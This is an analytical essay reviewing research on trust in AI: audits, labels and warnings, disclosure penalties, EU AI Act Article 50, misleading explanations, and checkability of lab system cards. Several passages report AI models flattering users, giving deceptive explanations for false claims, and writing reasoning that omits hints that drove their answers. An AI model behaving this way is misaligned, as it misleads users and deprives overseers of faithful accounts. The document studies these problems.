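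The Comptroller's review of the 32 companies came close to a backcheck, and it raised the number of violations found from one to 17. But the Comptroller's staff checked published audits, whereas the second team in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. The equivalent for hiring would be a second auditor drawing a sample of applicants from the employer's records, without letting the employer or the vendor choose it.

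Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, and the regulator acted on the results. New York sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to stop using a biased tool, so more truthful audits there might change what people know without making hiring fairer.

The result is least useful for broad claims, such as that a chatbot is safe. Two competent auditors could test the same chatbot with different questions and honestly reach different conclusions. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, as it did in Gujarat, they would have reason to choose easy, conventional tests over unusual ones that might reveal a new danger. Auditors could still use the Gujarat method for narrower claims, such as how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a fixed list of drugs.

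## What do labels and warnings on AI content do to trust?

Far more people see short notices about AI on social media and in chatbots than read audit reports. Some of these notices are provenance labels, which identify where content came from, such as "Made with AI" on a photograph. Others are risk warnings, which describe something that could go wrong, such as a chatbot giving false answers. The difference matters because people can know where a picture came from without knowing whether it is misleading.

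In April 2024, Meta announced that it would put "Made with AI" on photos created with AI tools, according to Leibowicz in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (2024). Users soon complained that the label appeared on photos they had only touched up, for example by extending a background, and Meta changed it to "AI Info". Leibowicz adds that the amount of editing is also a poor guide to whether content misleads, since a video of a president could mislead people if AI had supplied a single swear word.

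### How an accurate label can mislead

When only some items have a warning, people may take the others to be true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings that said fact-checkers had disputed a story. According to Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. They rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate when other false headlines had one, apparently because they assumed that somebody had checked every headline. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

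A missing label is stronger evidence that an image is real when the platform labels more of its AI content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that contained standard AI markers, and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample of high-risk content. Suppose a feed has 100 realistic images, of which AI made 30, and the platform labels ten of those 30. Of the 90 unlabelled images, 20 are AI-made, so an unlabelled image has a 22% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% if the platform used no labels. The missing label is therefore weak evidence that the image is a real photograph, and no evidence that its caption is true.

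People may also take a provenance label as a judgment of accuracy. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the claims were true, and half of the images were AI-made. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

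| Claim | Image | Correct judgements in the groups with labels, compared with no labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-made | More |
| True | AI-made | Fewer |
| False | Human-made | Fewer |
| True | Human-made | No clear difference |

People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, but labels also made them less likely to believe true claims. The groups with labels scored 0.41 on a measure of how well people told true claims from false ones, where zero means not at all, and the group without labels scored 0.47. That difference is tiny and barely significant, so the labels probably shifted errors from false claims to true ones more than they increased the total. The researchers had to write the true captions for AI images because they found too few real examples. Posts that pair AI images with true claims may be more common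 now, which would make the lost belief in true claims more important.

A label can also mislead people if they take it as proof that the company has dealt with the problem. A user who sees a warning about a chatbot's flattery may reasonably assume, perhaps wrongly, that someone tested the warning and found that it helped.

### Doubting the source but accepting the argument

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a provenance label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, so the result is a better guide to the whole population than the results of most online experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

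The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation. Perceived accuracy fell less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so part of the reaction may have been to its novelty.

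*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion more directly. In the study, 1,601 Americans gave their view of a policy, read a message in favour of it and gave their view again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, which covered four little-discussed topics such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

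On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone (94.6%) believed the AI label, but it made no significant difference to how much their support changed. Compared with no label, the estimated effect was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a modest reduction in persuasion is possible but a large one is unlikely. The label also didn't significantly change ratings of accuracy, unlike in the British study. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues' label named only ChatGPT.

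Other research is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still shift towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after.

It isn't obvious that the AI label should have reduced persuasion in the experiment. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and an accurate argument isn't worse because a machine wrote it. The result is more worrying for policymakers who hope labels will make AI propaganda less persuasive, though the study didn't test false messages or messages tailored to individual readers.

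### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots often agree with their users and flatter them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects people from it. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

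Everyone except a comparison group saw a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| | Basic | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
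|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
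| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and may offer "a false sense of protection". The contrast is weaker than this suggests. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and most of the changes in perception are smaller than that. The effects on people's belief that they were in the right are nearly as large as some of the statistically significant effects, and their confidence intervals extend to about −0.20, so a useful effect remains possible. The evidence against a useful effect is stronger for people's intention to repair the conflict, where the strongest warning's interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which rules out a benefit of 0.15.

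One explanation they offer is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood. None of the banners reduced that feeling. People may also have thought that the warning applied to others.

Warnings can work better than this. DISARM, Smith and colleagues' interface for tagging a chatbot's manipulative replies, greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. It tagged individual replies, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stayed the same whether or not the latest reply was flattering. The chatbots and outcomes also differed, so the comparison can't show which feature of DISARM made the difference. It does suggest that companies shouldn't dismiss all warnings because a fixed banner worked poorly. To copy DISARM, though, they would need a reliable way to detect flattering replies.

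### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Labels depend partly on people admitting that they used AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. They attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy, meaning that using AI seemed less proper. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust.

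Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people already knew about it, so objections to AI use alone don't seem to explain the drop. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, so hiding it risks a larger loss of trust than disclosing it.

The gamble can be written as a simple inequality. Let D be the trust someone loses by disclosing, E the trust they lose if exposed, and p the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about being trusted does better by staying silent if:

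p × E < D

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 25 (invented figures), hiding it loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. Honest people then lose trust, while those who hide their AI use usually keep it. This resembles the adverse selection that can undermine a lax certification seal, because the people who disclose may be more trustworthy than those who don't.

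Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written either by professionals or by an AI model, and sometimes deliberately mislabelled the source. Participants trusted the AI's text more than the professionals', but they also trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. A dishonest publisher could therefore win the most trust by passing off AI text as a professional's work. A review in *LLM or Human?* (2026) likewise finds that disclosure often lowers trust across different fields, and cites a study in which people rated AI-written adverts above human ones, but by a smaller margin once they knew the source.

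There is also evidence that disclosure can raise trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure settled the question and increased trustworthiness. But abstracts that AI had only edited scored highest for clarity, while those it had written entirely scored lowest for quality and trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod and Cools studied 40 news readers and found that some disclosures about AI lowered trust and others did not. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising has both raised and lowered trust.

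The penalty is therefore common but not universal. It may depend on whether people already suspect AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which humans had written all the Airbnb profiles. Believing that AI had written a profile reduced trust only among people who thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. The penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal, but Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that nobody yet knows whether it will.

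### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

A compulsory rule can make disclosure a better choice by making exposure more likely and more damaging. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the article into four duties. "Providers" develop AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own name. "Deployers" are organisations or professionals that use these systems.

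| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | This is obvious anyway |
| Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text | Add marks that software can read, so that the output is detectable as AI-made | Standard editing help, or changes that aren't substantial |
| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system | Some police uses |
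| Deployers that publish deepfakes, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

The other three duties also have exceptions for some police uses. Providers of generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, and that grace period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines for breaking any of the four duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

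*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the EU AI Act's content-marking rules took effect on 2 December while common EU standards for marking and detection were still in preparation. It also reports that Poland's enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up.

The duties will inform the public unevenly. A notice that users must search for in a menu or the terms of use doesn't count, but the machine-readable mark can be invisible. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark without a detector. Because edited text is exempt, readers who take a missing label on a news article as a sign of human authorship will also sometimes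 be wrong.

The Commission says it wants people to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", but Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to disclose only that the chatbot is AI, not that it flatters people or makes mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues' basic banner gave much the same information and had no detectable effect. The duty can still protect someone who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person, but a company can meet it without helping users judge the chatbot's advice.

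Complying with labelling rules can lead people to trust a company. Companies may follow a code of practice to show that they mark and label content properly. According to the European Commission, those that do will benefit from "increased trust" from regulators and the general public, and authorities may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Following the code is a reason to trust that a company marks its output, but not that the output is accurate or the chatbot safe.

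### Who benefits from a warning that changes only opinions

Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had agreed to finish a conversation, so it couldn't show whether a warning would have led them to close the chat and ask a friend. They did say they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again, and anyone who does use it less will encounter less flattery. The study also measured only intentions and didn't check whether participants later apologised. A warning might therefore protect some users in ways the study missed.

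For people who keep using the chatbot, though, the evidence suggests that a fixed banner gives little protection. The benefit to the company is more certain, because a banner is cheap and the company can point to it when someone complains. Making the chatbot less flattering could cost more, because people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. If the company presents the banner as its solution to flattery, the warning mainly protects the company, whether or not anyone intended that.

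Users need to know about risks that a company can't remove, even if many of them ignore the notice. Every current chatbot, for example, sometimes gets facts wrong. Flattery, however, depends at least partly on how a chatbot is designed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could offer several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions before taking the user's side. A company could compare such a change with a warning banner by measuring what users do about the quarrel, as well as what they think of the chatbot.

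## Can an AI system's explanations make people trust it when they should not?

Explanations are supposed to help users find a chatbot's wrong answers. If the system shows why it gave an answer, users can look for a flaw and reject the answer when they find one. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes can't help them do this, because it applies to every answer.

Interfaces offer several kinds of explanation:

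| What users see | Example from a medical app | What users still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "Probably a muscle strain, because the pain began after lifting" | Whether these reasons produced the answer |
| Highlighted factors | The words in a patient's notes that counted most | Whether other facts mattered too |
| Sources | A link to a hospital's web page | Whether the page supports the answer |
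| A confidence score | "87% certain" | Whether answers with this score are right 87% of the time |
| Visible reasoning | The text a chatbot writes while working towards its answer, or a summary of it | Whether the text leaves out something that influenced the answer |

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. It is faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but the loan officer is shown low income as the reason. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would name the postcode, and the officer might then realise something was wrong with the model.

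Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation usually describes why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave that answer. The explanation can still be useful, since a valid proof supports a theorem however the chatbot came up with it. Whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer matters more when users can't check the reasons themselves, or when their question is about the system, such as whether it discriminates.

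Users can't easily tell which explanations are faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A faithful explanation can even reduce trust in a good system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A company that picks explanations by how much users trust them will therefore tend to favour plausible ones, whether or not they are faithful.

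### Empty explanations

An experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suggests that a reason can persuade people even if it has no content. A researcher approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. The researcher gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more.

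| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but not at all for a large one. This is weak evidence that any reason will do, though writers often cite it as proof. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that, across both kinds of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so the difference could easily be chance. It also describes a partial replication by Folkes in 1985 that did not reproduce the result. People in that study were more willing to help someone who felt sick than someone who didn't want to wait, so they were listening to the reason.

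Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, using a mock-up of a diet app that recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third group was told how the app supposedly used those details and how certain its results were.

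| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust is hard to attribute to chance even with so few people, but a gap of four salads would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother would accept it if the alternatives were much worse for her diet. The study is therefore better evidence that empty explanations raise trust than that they lead to bad decisions. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise they can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

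### Fair-looking explanations of an unfair model

An explanation with plenty of content can mislead people more seriously. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, although law students had unanimously said it should not. They then showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three simplified explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use.

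| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that mentioned none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each explanation matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. Other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender, so an explanation that mentions neither can still predict nearly all of the model's decisions. An explanation can therefore match a model's decisions without faithfully describing how the model makes them. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when someone attaches a fair-looking explanation to an unfair model.

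Each group had about ten students, so one person's answer moved a result by roughly ten points, which is too little to explain a gap between 9% and 88%. But the participants were students, not judges, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the model to be objectionable. Their study shows that fairwashing can work, but it didn't measure how often companies do it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's study also suggests a defence. They let six other students explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it. A regulator who can question a model is therefore in a much better position than one who reads the explanation its maker has chosen.

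### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose an AI system advises a user on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The numbers for how often the user follows the advice are invented.

| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| **All advice followed** | **84** | **92** |
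| Errors from rejecting right advice | 4 | 2 |
| Errors from following wrong advice | 8 | 14 |
| **All errors** | **12** | **16** |

The user now makes 16 errors instead of 12, even though the rise in reliance looks like a success, as it did with the paid badge on the medical apps. Errors rose because the explanations made bad advice more convincing, and the user was already accepting most of the good advice.

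More reliance doesn't always do harm. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the rise in how often people follow right advice, and *w* the rise in how often they follow wrong advice. If all errors are equally costly, decisions get worse when:

(1 − a) × w > a × r

For advice that is right 80% of the time, explanations lower a user's accuracy only if *w* is more than four times *r*. In the example, *r* is 2.5 percentage points and *w* is 30. A user who had been ignoring half of the right advice would have gained from explanations that made them follow all the advice, since they would then have been right 80 times in 100. Explanations that only make people defer move their accuracy towards the system's, which helps people who would do worse than the system and harms those who would do better.

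Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that several earlier studies had found explanations improved people's decisions, but had used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people would have done better still by always following the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test.

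On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice with a confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the advice reached 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes.

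The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so decisions didn't get worse overall as they do in the invented example. But users' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to their own accuracy. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score. The group that saw explanations was not significantly more accurate.

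### Arguments for false claims

The explanations for the reviews were mostly highlighted words, but a language model can write an argument for almost any claim, including a false one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of news headlines on a five-point scale. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. The explanations came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, and the researchers kept only the better ones.

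When an AI system gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is harder to interpret, because people often have roughly the right view of a headline to begin with, which leaves an honest explanation little to change.

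Explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't support their conclusion. People apparently notice faulty logic more easily than a false premise, which they would have to look up.

### Citations

Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot. They varied whether its answers were right, included explanations and linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources, which gave people somewhere to look things up, increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

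*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised people's trust in ChatGPT's answers even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised it more. In the study, 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some people saw random links taken from other participants' questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

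People checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering the mouse over a link counted as checking. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation (7.73). Sceptical people may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. Still, the two studies are compatible if people learn from sources when they read them but are otherwise reassured by seeing them there.

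Even the relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' study did not faithfully explain ChatGPT's answers. The researchers found them through a web search after ChatGPT had written each answer, so the cited pages could not have influenced it.

Making evidence easier to check may not be enough to change how much people rely on an AI system. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about research papers that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. The 26 people who tried it trusted the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface (Cohen's d of 0.44), but they did not rely on it significantly less. A study this small could easily miss a modest change. Ibrahim and colleagues saw a similar split between opinion and behaviour with their banners about flattery.

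### Confidence scores and confident wording

A confidence score can improve decisions only if high-scoring answers are right more often and users can do better than the system on low-scoring ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people sensibly followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The review also finds that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate.

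In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made no difference to how confident participants were in their decisions. Participants were more confident when the AI's advice was correct, but the certainty it displayed had a larger effect (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness).

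It isn't clear what a chatbot's confidence score measures. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be a habit of speech learned in training, and that users may overtrust a precise number even if the scores are accurate on average. If 100 answers say "87% certain" and 87 of them are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from them which 13 answers are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that training may also favour confident wording, because people prefer answers that sound certain.

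### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is often an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, though users may take it for a full one. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

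Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning, which takes users a step further from the underlying process. To see how such text affects people, they gave groups of 25 high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

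| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only among people who saw the one-sided argument, by about 4 points. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, so that rise could be chance, and so could the 7-point fall among people who saw both sides.

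More troubling, people rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, and the AI's actual reasoning only 56.5%. The argument had no connection to that reasoning, because a different model had written it afterwards.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an AI's visible reasoning. Each of the 800 participants was shown a situation in a picture and a short text, with an AI's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind that judgement. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the reasoning.

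| Reasoning | Share who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell as the errors became more obvious, so people weren't accepting the reasoning blindly. But most of them didn't notice a missing step, the most common flaw in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models. An influence that a model never mentions, like the hints in Anthropic's test, would presumably be even harder to notice. Ordinary readers may also notice fewer errors than the people in the study, because the researchers asked everyone whether the reasoning contained one.

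Confident wording such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds that someone reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not change trust. Trust was much more closely related to whether people agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82). A company that surveyed its users about trust would see no sign that they had become less careful.

### Designs that make people check

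Some interfaces reduce over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they rely on the AI. One asked users to decide before they saw the advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. In a task about choosing healthier food, the 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Danry and colleagues note that users found these designs more mentally demanding, which could discourage people from using them in real life.

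It is understandable that people dislike the work of checking an AI's advice. When the advice is right 80% of the time, four checks out of five will find nothing wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Larger rewards for being right also made people more careful.

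Many explanations fail, perhaps because people can't easily check them. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph of medical reasoning may take as much knowledge as making the diagnosis. An explanation that quotes the relevant sentence of a guideline and links to it is easier to check.

Making people more sceptical isn't enough either. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several designs reduced over-reliance on a language model without making people better at deciding when to rely on it. Users can reject more wrong advice simply by rejecting more advice overall.

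Companies therefore can't choose a good explanation by asking users which they like. In an earlier study, Buçinca, Gajos and Glassman found that artificial tasks, such as predicting an AI's decision from its explanation, also failed to predict how explanations performed when people made real decisions. A more direct test is to mix wrong answers with right ones and count how many of each users accept. A company that runs this test may find that users accept the most wrong answers when they see the explanation they like best.

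## How much can readers check in AI labs' safety reports?

The public depends largely on a lab's own reports to learn whether its new model has dangerous abilities. A lab publishes a system card for each new model and a safety framework that sets out the lab's own rules. It may also publish a risk report, in which it argues that the danger remaining after all the safeguards is acceptable, and incident disclosures, which describe things that went wrong.

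Labs publish many of these documents when they release a model, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore calls for structured safety documents before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### Which claims an outsider could check

A single system card can mix claims that anyone could test with claims that readers have to take on trust. The examples below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a model for writing software.

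| Basis of the claim | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A public benchmark | The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications | Run the benchmark again |
| A named outside tester | The security firm Irregular measured an 86% success rate in simulated network attacks | Ask Irregular whether the summary is fair |
| A private test | The model passed 80% of the scenarios in Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks | Check whether the figures fit together |
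| Staff judgement | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Assess the reasons OpenAI gives |
| Withheld evidence | An internal report has more detail on the safeguards | Nothing |

Even OpenAI's score on the public benchmark, CVE-Bench, is harder to check than it looks. The company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it also plans to test versions of its models that hardly ever refuse a request. The version customers get may refuse to attack a website, so an outsider could measure a lower score even if OpenAI reported its own honestly.

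The Cyber Range figure is easy to misread because OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model could fail most of its attempts and still score 80%. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI explained the scoring.

One benefit of keeping a test private is that the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. OpenAI, for example, has never published one set of questions about biological threats, which it wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific. Outsiders can repeat a public test, but a model may do well on it from memory.

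### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100, and each indicator has notes on what the company must publish to satisfy it. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The indicators include whether a company discloses the results of its risk tests, its protections for whistleblowers and how much water it used in training.

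| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original | Original | Revised |

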